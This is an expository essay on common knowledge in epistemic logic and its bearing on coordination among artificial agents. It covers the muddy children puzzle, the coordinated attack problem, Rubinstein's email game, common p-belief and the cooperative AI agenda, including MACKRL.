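# Common knowledge among artificial agents: epistemic logic and cooperative AI

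## What it means for a group of machines to know something

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every level. Traffic lights show why the extra levels matter. Suppose every driver knows that red means stop and green means go. A driver approaching a green light still has reason to brake unless she knows that the drivers on the crossing road know the rule too. Artificial agents that work together are in a similar position, since the right action for one often depends on what another will do, which depends on what the other knows. Much of the work on the subject is motivated by the practical question of what such agents, and the people they act for, must already share before they can coordinate.

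The philosopher David Lewis introduced the concept of common knowledge in his 1969 study of conventions, and the economist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976. The standard treatment for machines is *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by the computer scientists Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. They apply epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge, to groups of agents, which can be negotiators, robots, or even the wires and message buffers inside a computer.

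### Runs, points and local states

*Common knowledge revisited* (1996), by the same four authors, presents a compact version of the model. An agent's *local state* is all the information it has at a given moment. A *global state*, written (s_e, s_1, ..., s_n), consists of the local states of all n agents and a state s_e for the environment, which records whatever else is relevant. A *run* is one complete history of the group, which assigns a global state to each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *point* (r, m) is run r at time m. An *interpreted system* is the set of all possible runs, together with a rule that determines which basic facts hold at each global state.

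Two points are *indistinguishable* to agent i if i has the same local state at both. Agent i knows a fact φ at a point, written K_i φ, if φ holds at every point indistinguishable to i from that one.

A toy system makes this concrete. Machine A watches a valve. If the valve is open, A sends one message to machine B; if it is shut, A sends nothing. The network sometimes loses messages. That gives three runs:

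- *shut*: the valve is shut and A sends nothing;
- *lost*: the valve is open and the message disappears;
- *delivered*: the valve is open and the message arrives.

Just after the message should have arrived, A has the same local state in *lost* and *delivered*, and B has the same local state in *shut* and *lost*. In *delivered*, both machines know that the valve is open. B knows this because a message arrives only in runs where the valve is open. But A does not know that B knows, because A cannot rule out *lost*, where B does not know.

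Four further operators describe the group.

| Written | Read as | Holds at a point when |
|---|---|---|
| E φ | everyone knows φ | K_i φ holds for every member i |
| E^k φ | "everyone knows that", k times over | E^1 φ is E φ, and E^(k+1) φ is E applied to E^k φ |
| D φ | φ is distributed knowledge | φ holds at every point that looks the same as the present one to all members at once |
| C φ | φ is common knowledge | E^k φ holds for every k = 1, 2, 3, ... |

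A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the example of deadlock, where processes are stuck waiting for one another. The group has distributed knowledge of the deadlock before any single process knows of it, and a detection algorithm turns that distributed knowledge into knowledge held by an individual process.

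C is defined by an infinite list of conditions, but a graph makes it manageable. In this graph, a line labelled i joins any two points that agent i cannot tell apart. E^k φ holds at a point exactly when φ is true at every point reachable in k steps along the members' lines. C φ holds exactly when φ is true at every point reachable in any number of steps, which can be checked in a finite system with an ordinary graph search. In the valve system, one of A's lines leads from *delivered* to *lost*, and one of B's lines leads from *lost* to *shut*. So in *delivered*, E holds of "the valve is open", but E^2 fails, and therefore C fails too.

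Two laws capture how common knowledge behaves. One is the fixed-point property:

C(φ) if and only if E(φ and C(φ)).

In words, a fact is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that it is true and that it is common knowledge. The other is the induction rule, a way of proving that common knowledge exists:

If φ implies E(ψ and φ) at every point of the system, then φ implies C(ψ) at every point.

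Suppose that whenever a situation φ arises, everyone knows that it has arisen and that some fact ψ is true. Then whenever φ arises, ψ is common knowledge. The argument proceeds one level at a time. Everyone knows that φ holds, and φ guarantees that everyone knows ψ, so everyone knows that everyone knows ψ, and so on. Fagin and colleagues stress that the agents gain all these levels together by being in the right situation, rather than by deriving them one by one, which might take forever.

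### Three children, two of them muddy

The muddy children puzzle shows that the levels affect what agents can do. Three children, Ann, Ben and Cal, can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Ann and Ben have mud on theirs. Their father announces, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time.

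We can write each possible world as three digits, for Ann, Ben and Cal in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The eight possible worlds are 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011 and 111, and the true one is 110. A child cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in that child's own digit. If we draw the worlds as the corners of a cube, each edge joins one such pair.

Let m stand for "at least one child is muddy", which is true everywhere except at 000. At 110 Ann considers 110 and 010 possible, Ben considers 110 and 100 possible, and Cal considers 110 and 111 possible. All of these worlds contain a muddy child, so everyone knows m before the father speaks. But E^2 m fails, because Ann considers 010 possible, and in 010 Ben would see two clean faces and consider 000 possible. So Ann does not know that Ben knows m.

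| Stage | Worlds left | Effect at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | all eight | everyone knows m, but E^2 m fails |
| After the announcement | all except 000 | m is common knowledge; no child knows their own state |
| After the first round of "no" | 110, 101, 011, 111 | Ann and Ben each know that they are muddy |
| After Ann and Ben say "yes" | 110 | Cal knows that he is clean |

The announcement rules out 000. The first round of "no" rules out 100, 010 and 001, because the only muddy child would have seen two clean faces and, with 000 ruled out, would have answered "yes". Ann had been unsure between 110 and 010, and Ben between 110 and 100. Only 110 remains for each of them, so both now know they are muddy.

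Without the announcement, the children would learn nothing, however often the father asked. In the full cube, every child must answer "no" in every world, so the answers rule out no corners.

With k muddy children, the all-clean world lies exactly k steps away from the true one. E^(k-1) m therefore holds before the father speaks and E^k m does not. Halpern and Moses give the general result: E^k m is enough for the muddy children to work out their condition, and E^(k-1) m is not. Each extra level of "everyone knows" thus decides whether some group can complete its task. The father supplies more than the children need, since his words create common knowledge and they could manage with level k. (In the coordinated attack problem, where two generals must strike at the same moment, no finite level is enough.)

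How the father tells the children his statement, m, matters as much as what it says. If he took each child aside and whispered it, nothing useful would follow. Fagin and colleagues add a case in which each child has secretly bugged all the others. Every child then knows that every child has heard the father, but m is still not common knowledge. A public announcement makes it common knowledge because all the children know both m and that they are in a situation where everyone has just learned it, which is the condition in the induction rule.

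The puzzle also depends on a good deal of prior common knowledge. With three muddy children, if Ann thinks it possible that Ben thinks it possible that Cal did not hear the father, she cannot answer "yes" at the third question, even if Cal heard perfectly well. The children's eyesight, honesty and intelligence must be common knowledge too. Halpern and Moses describe two sources of such knowledge, taken from Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall's work on language. People can witness an event together, or they can belong to a community whose members all know certain things, as licensed drivers know what a red light means. For a machine, the counterpart of community membership is information that a designer puts into it before it joins the system. It is much harder to reproduce the effect of witnessing an event together by sending messages.

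### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Under the definition of K_i, an agent can know a fact without storing it, being aware of it or being able to report it. The modeller works out what the agent's local state guarantees across the whole set of runs. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an external, information-based notion of knowledge. For example, if a thermostat's contact is closed only at points of the system where the room is below 18 degrees, then a thermostat with a closed contact knows that the room is below 18 degrees, even though it represents nothing about rooms.

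The same holds for a language model if we take its local state to be its weights and the text in its context window. The model knows whatever is true at every point where those weights and that text occur together, even if nothing in its activations corresponds to the fact. The definition can also be stricter than everyday speech. If a user types in a true report but could have typed the same words when they were false, the model does not know that the report is true, because the report is false in some other run with the same context.

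A modeller has to decide what counts as an agent's information, and the choice changes the results. If the local state is only the current contents of memory, an agent can forget, because two different pasts may leave it in the same state and it then no longer knows which one occurred. Halpern and Moses often use the agent's complete history instead to prove that something is impossible. The complete history gives the agent as much knowledge as any interpretation of this kind could, so a task that is impossible with it is impossible under all of them.

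The obvious objection to this account is that it makes agents *logically omniscient*. If an agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then both hold at every point it considers possible, so ψ does too, and the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows everything that is true at all points, which includes all of mathematics. A machine that stores the product of two large primes therefore knows the two factors, though it may have no practical way of finding them. Both properties hold no matter which points the modeller lets agents consider possible.

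Fagin and colleagues agree that it is unreasonable to expect robots to be logically omniscient, and note that a slow-witted muddy child might have all the information needed and still fail to answer. They separate two uses of the word "know". The idealised notion is often harmless when a designer analyses a system from outside. For an agent that has to act on what it knows, they offer *algorithmic knowledge*, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi also develop in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a question and the agent's local data as input. The agent algorithmically knows φ if the algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about φ. Under this definition, the machine with the large product knows the factors only if its algorithm can find them.

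However, algorithmic knowledge obeys hardly any general laws unless one first restricts the class of algorithms, because an algorithm can be slow, incomplete or wrong. The idealisation strengthens impossibility results, since if perfect reasoners cannot coordinate with the information they have, limited ones cannot be guaranteed to do so either. The objection matters more for claims that some level of knowledge is *enough* for a task. For example, E^k suffices for the muddy children only if they can do the reasoning.

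Reasoning about common knowledge is also computationally hard for whoever analyses the system. Fagin and colleagues examine how hard it is to decide whether a formula is valid, meaning true at every point of every model. With two or more agents and only the operators K_i, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula. Adding C makes it EXPTIME-complete, so any correct procedure needs time exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. Checking common knowledge in a given finite system is far easier because the search through the graph settles it, although the graph may be enormous.

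### What everyone knows before anything happens

Any fact that holds at every point of a system is common knowledge at every point, because no path through the graph leads to a point where it fails. Halpern and Moses note that this is true even if the agents observe nothing. This result has large consequences for coordination. The runs of a system are usually the histories that can occur when each agent follows a particular *protocol*, a rule that fixes its action in each local state. Whatever is true of all those runs is common knowledge, including the protocols.

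The valve system depends on this. Because A sends a message only when the valve is open, B can learn from the message that it is open. If A might instead be running software that sends a message every time, B receives the same message and learns nothing about the valve. The modeller can represent B's doubt by adding runs for the other software, but the model then assumes it is common knowledge that A runs one of exactly two programs. Before sending any messages, agents in this framework already share a complete list of what could happen.

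In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) drop part of this assumption. In most earlier logics of strategic reasoning, either agents know nobody else's strategy or everybody's strategy is common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer add an *information perspective*, which is a set of sequences of agents. If the sequence *ba* is in the set, *b* knows *a*'s strategy. If *aba* is in it, *a* knows that *b* knows *a*'s strategy. *a*'s strategy is common knowledge in a group when the set contains every such sequence of group members ending in *a*.

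The main example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. The players build stacks that start with a 1. Player a sees that b holds a 1 and c holds a 2. She could tell b about the 1, but it is better to tell c about the 2 and let b work out that she must hold the 1 that has to come first, so that one hint gets two cards played. If b knows a's strategy, b will draw the right conclusion, but that is not enough for a to give the hint safely. If *ba* is in the set but *aba* is missing, b will understand the hint, but a does not know that she will.

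The paper's result on common knowledge concerns two agents who must agree on a value. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they have exchanged these values reliably. Agent a then picks the smaller value without announcing the choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the outcome is common knowledge between the two if and only if a's strategy is. This result depends largely on the secrecy of the choice, because b cannot observe it and can only infer it from the strategy. If agents could publicly announce what they had done, the announcement could take the strategy's place. The rules of the game also remain known to all, so even an uninformed b knows which moves are open to a. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that an algorithm can always check formulas without C in this logic, but whether one can do so for formulas containing C is an open question.

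### When the levels collapse into one

Machines can get common knowledge by sharing a memory, a method people mostly lack. Halpern and Moses consider processors whose knowledge is based on the contents of a shared memory. These processors all have the same information at every point, so they find the same points indistinguishable, and every line in the graph carries all their labels. Following a second line reaches no point that one line could not, because two points indistinguishable from a third are indistinguishable from each other. Whatever one processor knows is therefore common knowledge among them, and pooling their information adds nothing, so D, E, E^k and C are equivalent.

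The two valve machines could share a single register instead of a network, with A recording there whether the valve is open. If each machine's local state is exactly the register's contents, the run in which the message is lost no longer exists, and an open valve is common knowledge as soon as the register shows it. But if B reads the register only occasionally, or works from its own copy, A can again be unsure what B has seen, and the levels of group knowledge are no longer equivalent.

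## Why acting together requires common knowledge, and whether it can be reached

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described the *coordinated attack problem*. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills overlooking a valley, with the enemy below. They win if they attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured.

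Suppose that every message happens to get through. General A sends "attack at dawn", and B receives it. A does not know that it has arrived, and he knows that B would not attack without it, so A will not attack yet. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. Once it arrives, A knows that B knows of the plan, but B does not know that A knows this, so B has the same reason to hold back that A had. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but however many messages arrive, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived.

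### Two theorems about the generals

Halpern and Moses prove that the generals need common knowledge and that they cannot get it. They assume each general follows a deterministic protocol, so his history and clock reading determine what he does. A protocol is *correct* if neither general ever attacks without the other attacking at the same moment. Under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

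To prove this, let ψ stand for "both generals are attacking" and take a point where ψ holds. At any point A cannot tell apart from this one, A has the same history, so he attacks there too. Because the protocol is correct, B also attacks there. So ψ holds at every point A considers possible, which means A knows ψ, and the same argument works for B. Thus ψ implies E(ψ) at every point, and by the induction rule ψ implies C(ψ). The proof doesn't depend on messengers, so it applies to any action that agents must perform simultaneously.

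The impossibility theorem needs two more premises. First, neither general attacks if no message arrives at all. Second, communication is not guaranteed, which means that at any moment messages may stop arriving for good, and that a general who hears nothing considers it possible that his own messages were lost. Halpern and Moses conclude that under a correct protocol neither general ever attacks.

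The proof removes messages one at a time. If a fact is common knowledge, both generals know that it is. So if even one general has the same history at two points, the fact is common knowledge at both or at neither. In any run where messages arrive before dawn, the sender of the last one to arrive would have the same history at dawn if it had not arrived. The same facts are therefore common knowledge at dawn with or without that message. Repeating this step leads to a run in which no message arrives. Nobody attacks in that run, so ψ is not common knowledge there or in the original run. Since an attack requires common knowledge of ψ, neither general attacks in the original run.

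The premise about silence matters because if the generals had agreed beforehand to attack at dawn whatever happened, and both could see the dawn, they would need no messenger. Their plan would hold in every run, so it would be common knowledge from the start. With unreliable communication, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also have become so had no messages been delivered. An unreliable messenger therefore cannot make it common knowledge that the enemy is weak, although a shared clock can make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

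### Why guaranteed delivery is not enough

Even if messengers are reliable and every message eventually arrives, the same proof shows that messages create no new common knowledge when there is no limit on the delay. A sender who hears nothing still cannot tell whether his message has arrived.

Limiting the delay does not help either. Fagin and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob using a channel that delivers every message within ε units of time. For simplicity, suppose a message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε, and that this is common knowledge. At noon Alice sends a message μ that does not mention the time.

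- Bob may not receive μ until noon + ε, so Alice has to wait until then to know that Bob knows she sent it.
- When Bob receives μ, he considers it possible that she sent it that very moment. He must wait another ε before he is sure that Alice knows that he knows.
- Alice considers it possible that Bob's wait began at noon + ε. She must wait until noon + 2ε to know that it is over.

In general, "Alice knows that Bob knows", repeated k times, first becomes true at noon + kε. Common knowledge requires this for every k, so Alice and Bob never reach it, however small ε is. The graph of indistinguishable points shows why. Each pair of steps, one along Alice's line and one along Bob's, leads to a run in which she sends μ later by ε. Enough pairs lead to a run in which she has not sent it yet.

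The trouble comes from uncertainty about the delay, not from the delay itself. If every message took exactly ε, Alice's sending of μ would be common knowledge at noon + ε. A shared clock and a timestamp together have the same effect. Suppose Alice writes, "This message is being sent at time m; μ." Both know that a message sent at m arrives by m + ε, and both see the clock reach m + ε at the same time. At that moment it becomes common knowledge that she sent the message, although she has heard nothing back. The clock would not be enough without the timestamp, since Bob would still be unsure when she had sent μ. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (Ben-Zvi, 2011) studies such synchronous systems in general and treats the passage of time as a second channel of influence between distant processes, alongside messages.

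### The Halpern–Moses paradox

The clock works because it changes both agents' local states at the same instant. Common knowledge can only begin with such a simultaneous change, because everyone in the group knows when it holds, so nobody can acquire it before the others do. Fagin and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the members' local states always register an event simultaneously, as with a handshake, the event is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

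Real systems cannot guarantee perfect simultaneity. Formally, a system has *temporal imprecision* if, for every run r, time m and group of at least two agents, there are two members i and j and a point (r′, m′) such that

- i has the same local state at (r′, m′) as at (r, m), and
- j has the same local state at (r′, m′) as at (r, m+1).

When i cannot tell whether j has already moved on to its next state, no fact ever becomes common knowledge during a run. If φ is not common knowledge at (r, m), then it is not common knowledge at (r′, m′), because i has the same local state at both points. Then φ is not common knowledge at (r, m+1) either, because j has the same local state there as at (r′, m′). The same argument applies at every later moment.

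Fagin and colleagues argue that every practical system has some temporal imprecision if the model measures time finely enough. The muddy children, for example, do not all take in their father's words in the same millisecond, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that on this definition none of the new ideas in an online meeting become common knowledge, because the network delay fluctuates. They call this the Halpern–Moses paradox: coordination and agreement seem to require common knowledge, and real agents cannot attain it, yet they coordinate and agree all the time.

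Common knowledge can be unattainable even when it does not require the infinite list of conditions in its definition, which no finite agent could work through. Fagin and colleagues cite a result by Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman that if each agent has only finitely many possible local states, common knowledge is equivalent to E^k for some sufficiently large k. The impossibility results apply to these systems too, so there the agents cannot reach even that finite level. Intuitively, k is so large that the agents cannot count up to it.

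### Coarser time and looser coordination

Fagin and colleagues' first reply is to model time more coarsely. If the model divides time into rounds and all the children hear their father in round 1, his statement is common knowledge after that round. To decide when such a model is legitimate, they choose a specification of what the system should do and check whether the more detailed model also satisfies it.

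In their detailed model of the muddy children, each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process an utterance, and no child hears another's answer before giving their own. The specification requires each child to say "Yes" if they know whether they are muddy and "No" otherwise. A child who sees k muddy faces can meet it by answering "No" to the first k questions and "Yes" after that. This works in both models, so the coarse one is adequate for this specification. It would not be adequate if the specification also required the children to answer at exactly the same time.

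This reply justifies reasoning as if the agents had common knowledge, but not the claim that they have it. It doesn't help generals who must act at exactly the same time, and it can hide failures that matter. Halpern and Moses give the example of a database whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times. For a short period the sites hold inconsistent histories, and a program that consults two of them may act on the inconsistency.

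The other reply is to require less than perfect simultaneity. Let E^ε(φ) mean that there is an interval of length ε, containing the present, in which each member knows φ at some moment. Common knowledge is the weakest state X that satisfies X ⇔ E(φ and X). Replacing E with E^ε gives *ε-common knowledge*, which Alice and Bob have as soon as Alice sends μ. Removing the limit on the interval's length gives *eventual common knowledge*. Halpern and Moses also define a version based on each agent's own clock. Each of these states corresponds to a form of coordination.

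| The agents must act | State of knowledge | Communication that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| at the same instant | common knowledge | delivery within a known limit, a shared clock and timestamps |
| within ε of one another | ε-common knowledge | delivery within ε |
| at some time, if any of them acts | eventual common knowledge | guaranteed delivery, with no limit on the delay |
| when their own clocks show time T | timestamped common knowledge | delivery within a known limit, timestamps, and clocks that differ by at most a known amount |

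If messages always arrive within ε and the army can tolerate a gap of that length, general A can send the order and attack at once, and B can attack when he receives it. But if messengers can get lost, Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol can guarantee even that B will eventually follow A. The weaker states lack some familiar properties of knowledge. For example, E^ε(φ) and E^ε(not φ) can both hold if φ changes from true to false during the interval.

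These states treat all agents alike, but many tasks do not. Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, describe a car wash with three robots. One washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, and another washes the right side in 6. The third must start drying after both have finished, but no more than 5 minutes after whichever finishes first. The left-hand robot must therefore start at most 3 minutes before the right-hand one and at most 7 minutes after it. The state of knowledge the robots need consists of three linked facts, one for each robot, which may become true at different times.

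### Linking knowledge to events

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge. For each agent, they choose a *local event*, such as sending or receiving a message, that the agent always notices when it happens. Each agent's event must happen at some time in the run, and the agent must know φ whenever it does. Repeating this condition at every level gives a chain in which Alice knows, when she sends the message, that Bob will know, when he receives it, that Alice knew φ when she sent it, and so on.

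The main example has two generals who want to attack a city at sundown. Each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon the first general learns whether conditions will be good, and sends an emissary to tell the second. The emissary is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, and they can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown. Common knowledge in the traditional sense does not arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, the first general has common knowledge of the news when her emissary sets out, and the second has it when the message reaches her, so each can start preparing then.

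The definition works whenever the chosen events *co-occur*, meaning that in every run either all of them happen or none does, even if they are far apart in time. In one of Gonczarowski and Moses's formal games, the first player must commit to an attack by period 49, but her message takes at least 50 periods to arrive, so she commits before the second player knows anything about the prospects. The attack still succeeds every time.

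This approach does not require simultaneity, but it still requires guaranteed delivery, because sending and receiving do not co-occur if a message can get lost. It also limits what the agents can agree on. If Alice writes on a rainy Monday and Bob reads her letter on a sunny Tuesday, they can have common knowledge that she is certain it is raining "today" and he is certain it is not. Gonczarowski and Moses therefore restrict their agreement theorem to facts that do not change during a run. In the main example, the messenger lets the generals prepare in time, but they attack simultaneously only because both see the same sunset.

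### When failure has a finite cost

The generals so far insist on certainty. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even players who can accept some risk may fail to coordinate when they have many levels of knowledge but not common knowledge.

Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. In game *a* they each earn M if both play safe. In game *b* they each earn M if both take the risk. A player who takes the risk alone loses L, which is larger than M, and all other payoffs are zero. Only player 1 learns which game they are playing. In game *b* her computer sends a message to player 2's computer, and the two computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has probability ε of getting lost, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. If ε is 1%, the computers send 100 messages on average,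 so usually both players know that the game is *b*, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. Yet in the only equilibrium where player 1 plays safe in game *a*, both players always play safe, however many messages get through.

The proof again goes one message at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses a probability of 0.51 for game *a*. If player 2 receives nothing, either the game is *a*, with probability 0.51, or it is *b* and the first message got lost, with probability 0.49ε. Game *a* is far more likely, so player 2 plays safe. Now suppose player 1 knows that the game is *b* but receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out, the probability that her own message got lost is

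ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is slightly more than one half. In that case player 2 plays safe, and because L is larger than M, taking the risk is a bad bet. So player 1 plays safe as well. The same calculation applies after every further message.

*Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) proves the same result for a symmetric version of the game. A second equilibrium, in which both players always take the risk, disappears if taking it together in game *a* lowers their payoffs at all.

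The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better approximation in the same year as Rubinstein's paper. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on at every level. This keeps all the levels but requires less confidence at each one. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) describes their main finding that agents behave approximately as they did before if common knowledge is weakened to common p-belief, but not if the levels are cut off at a finite number.

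Common p-belief also has a finite test, which *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) applies to coordinated attack. The test is whether some event F is true now and, whenever F is true, everyone assigns probability at least p to F and at least p to the fact in question.

The email game fails this test for every p of one half or more. Any F that implies game *b* includes a case with the fewest messages. In that case, one player thinks it more likely than not that one fewer message was sent, which would make F false. That player therefore gives F a probability below one half.

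The automatic confirmations cause the failure, because player 1 reads a missing reply as a sign that her own message probably got lost. Suppose instead that in game *b* player 1's computer sends a single message, which arrives with probability 0.99, and nobody confirms it. If the message arrives, player 2 is certain that it did and player 1 assigns that probability 0.99, so it is common 0.99-belief that the game is *b*. If player 1 takes the risk after sending and player 2 takes it after receiving, player 1's expected payoff is 0.99M − 0.01L, which is positive as long as L is less than 99 times M.

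More generally, taking the risk is worthwhile if a player's confidence that the other will do the same is at least

p = L / (L + M).

For any finite L this threshold is below 1, so common p-belief at a high enough p can support coordination even when messages sometimes get lost. As L grows, the threshold approaches 1, and Halpern and Moses's generals, who accept no risk at all, have no reason to attack. Gonczarowski and Moses find the same division in their attack games. When a failed attack brings an infinite loss, the best equilibrium is for each player to attack as soon as their own part of common knowledge, in the new sense, holds. When the loss is finite, common p-belief replaces common knowledge and is again linked to events such as sending and receiving.

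## Common knowledge in the cooperative AI agenda and in trained agents

Cooperation became a research programme of its own in AI thirty years after Halpern and Moses published their theorems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It groups the necessary abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It discusses common knowledge under understanding, in three sentences and a footnote in a main text of about 33 pages. It cites neither *Reasoning About Knowledge* nor the work of Halpern and Moses.

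The agenda offers a useful way to sort the parties who have to share knowledge. *Vertical* coordination is between an AI system and its *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Horizontal* coordination is between several principals, whose preferences all count. Suppose two people own self-driving cars of different brands, and the cars could save fuel by driving close together. Each owner has a vertical problem with their own car and a horizontal problem with the other owner, which the cars must solve for them. Dafoe and colleagues leave the vertical problem largely to alignment research and treat the horizontal one as central to cooperative AI. But even when a system is perfectly aligned with its principal, the two may not know enough about each other to act together.

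### How many levels are enough

Dafoe and colleagues call a proposition common knowledge if it is known, known to be known, and so on "to a sufficiently high level". Their footnote explains that many scholars require infinitely many levels, which is probably too strong for humans. It then lists some ways to relax the requirement, drawing on the political scientist Michael Chwe:

- people need only be confident at each level, say over 90%, rather than certain;
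- a single recursive step may be enough;
- two or three levels may be enough in practice;
- people may treat certain cues, such as eye contact, as giving them all the levels.

What counts as "sufficiently high" depends on the task. The muddy children need one level for each muddy forehead, and in the coordinated attack problem no finite number of levels is enough.

Eye contact relaxes the requirement of common knowledge less than it seems to. When two people look at each other, both recognise the situation they are in. This meets the condition in the induction rule, so they reach every level of mutual knowledge at once, if we ignore tiny differences in when they notice.

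Requiring 90% confidence at every level amounts to common p-belief with p = 0.9. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of a mistake, as in Dafoe and colleagues' own Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare. One hunter's payoffs are:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1 | −1.2 |
| Hunt hare | 0 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of game *b* in Rubinstein's email example, with M = 1 and L = 1.2. The threshold L / (L + M) is 1.2/2.2 = 6/11, or about 55%, so hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is at least that likely to hunt stag too. A hunter who is 90% confident that the partner will do so should hunt stag. But if the loss from hunting stag alone were 20 times the gain from a shared stag, the threshold would be 20/21, or about 95%, and 90% confidence would not be enough.

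Even when hunters know all the payoffs, they cannot use them to predict what their partner will do, because both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues propose communication as the solution. If one hunter can say "Stag" and be understood, the other does best to hunt stag, and so the first does too. But the channel matters. In Rubinstein's game, automatic confirmations over an unreliable network kept both players from taking the risk.

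### When shared knowledge does harm

Dafoe and colleagues also warn that knowing more about each other can undermine cooperation. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a fixed number of times. In each round, both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. Dafoe and colleagues argue that if the players have E^k-knowledge of the number of rounds, with k at least equal to that number, backward induction leads them to defect immediately. With fewer levels of knowledge, the induction cannot reach the first round.

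In a three-round game, defecting in round 3 earns more whatever the other player does, and there are no later rounds to affect, so a player who knows that this is the last round defects. In round 2, cooperating is pointless for a player who knows that the other will defect in round 3 regardless. To know this, the player must know that the other knows the number of rounds and is rational, meaning that they choose whatever earns most given what they know. Round 1 adds another level of knowledge to both requirements. The argument therefore uses E^3-knowledge of the number of rounds and E^2-knowledge that the players are rational. For n rounds, it uses E^(n−1)-knowledge of rationality, a premise that Dafoe and colleagues do not mention.

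This premise is demanding because it must still hold after an unexpected move. Under the argument, rational players never cooperate in round 1. If one player does so anyway and the other starts to doubt that player's rationality, cooperating early may benefit the first player. So even players with common knowledge of the number of rounds can have reason to cooperate for a while.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a case in which the agents' principals suffer the harm. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The principals care only about the lower of the two numbers. Each agent earns that number plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. A rational agent therefore never chooses 7, an agent that knows its partner is rational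 never chooses 6, and so on down to 0, where each agent earns 2 and the principals get nothing. The last of these seven steps requires E^6-knowledge of rationality.

Keeping the agents ignorant of each other would not prevent this outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms also reach it if they are based only on the agent's own payoff, and such algorithms do not involve reasoning about anyone's rationality.

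### Common ground

Section 4.2.1 of the agenda covers *common ground*, the background knowledge that the parties to an exchange presume they share, such as a vocabulary. Common ground takes effort to build but makes later communication easier. American Sign Language takes far longer to learn than the few exact signs scuba divers use, but it can express far more. Machines often use fixed protocols that work in one narrow domain. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that common ground is hardest to establish between humans and machines. Because common ground is only presumed, a person and a machine may assume different meanings without noticing.

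Dafoe and colleagues write that all signals are meaningless without common ground. But in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), a sender and a receiver can learn to coordinate without interpreting the signal in the same way. They act in separate environments and have no common observations except the signal and the reward, but both can tell from the reward when they have succeeded, which is how they learn. This does not help partners who must coordinate on their first attempt.

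### Agents that see each other

Dafoe and colleagues give one example to support their claim that attention to common knowledge has been productive in AI. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) introduces a method called MACKRL. It applies to a *Dec-POMDP*, a task in which several agents, each seeing only part of the situation, act step by step for one shared reward. The agents can pool all their information during training, but afterwards each must act only on what it sees itself. They often learn to ignore useful observations, because acting on that information would make them less predictable to their teammates.

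MACKRL relies on agents seeing each other, which is similar to eye contact. Suppose each agent sees everything within a certain distance without error, and these distances are common knowledge. Agents A and B are within each other's range. Agent C sees both, but neither sees C. Then the positions of A and B are common knowledge between A and B, while C shares no common knowledge with either. Foerster and colleagues prove that if all members of a group see one another, whatever they all see is common knowledge among them. If any member cannot see another, the group as a whole has no common knowledge of this kind.

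Each agent can therefore work out by itself what is common knowledge in its group. It feeds this into its own copy of a policy, which is identical for every member, and the policy returns a joint action, such as "A attacks and B retreats". The agent then carries out its own part. All members get the same joint action without exchanging messages. If the policy chooses at random, the copies might draw different joint actions, so the agents also share a random seed, a number that makes their draws match. After training, they can take the most probable joint action instead, which doesn't require a seed.

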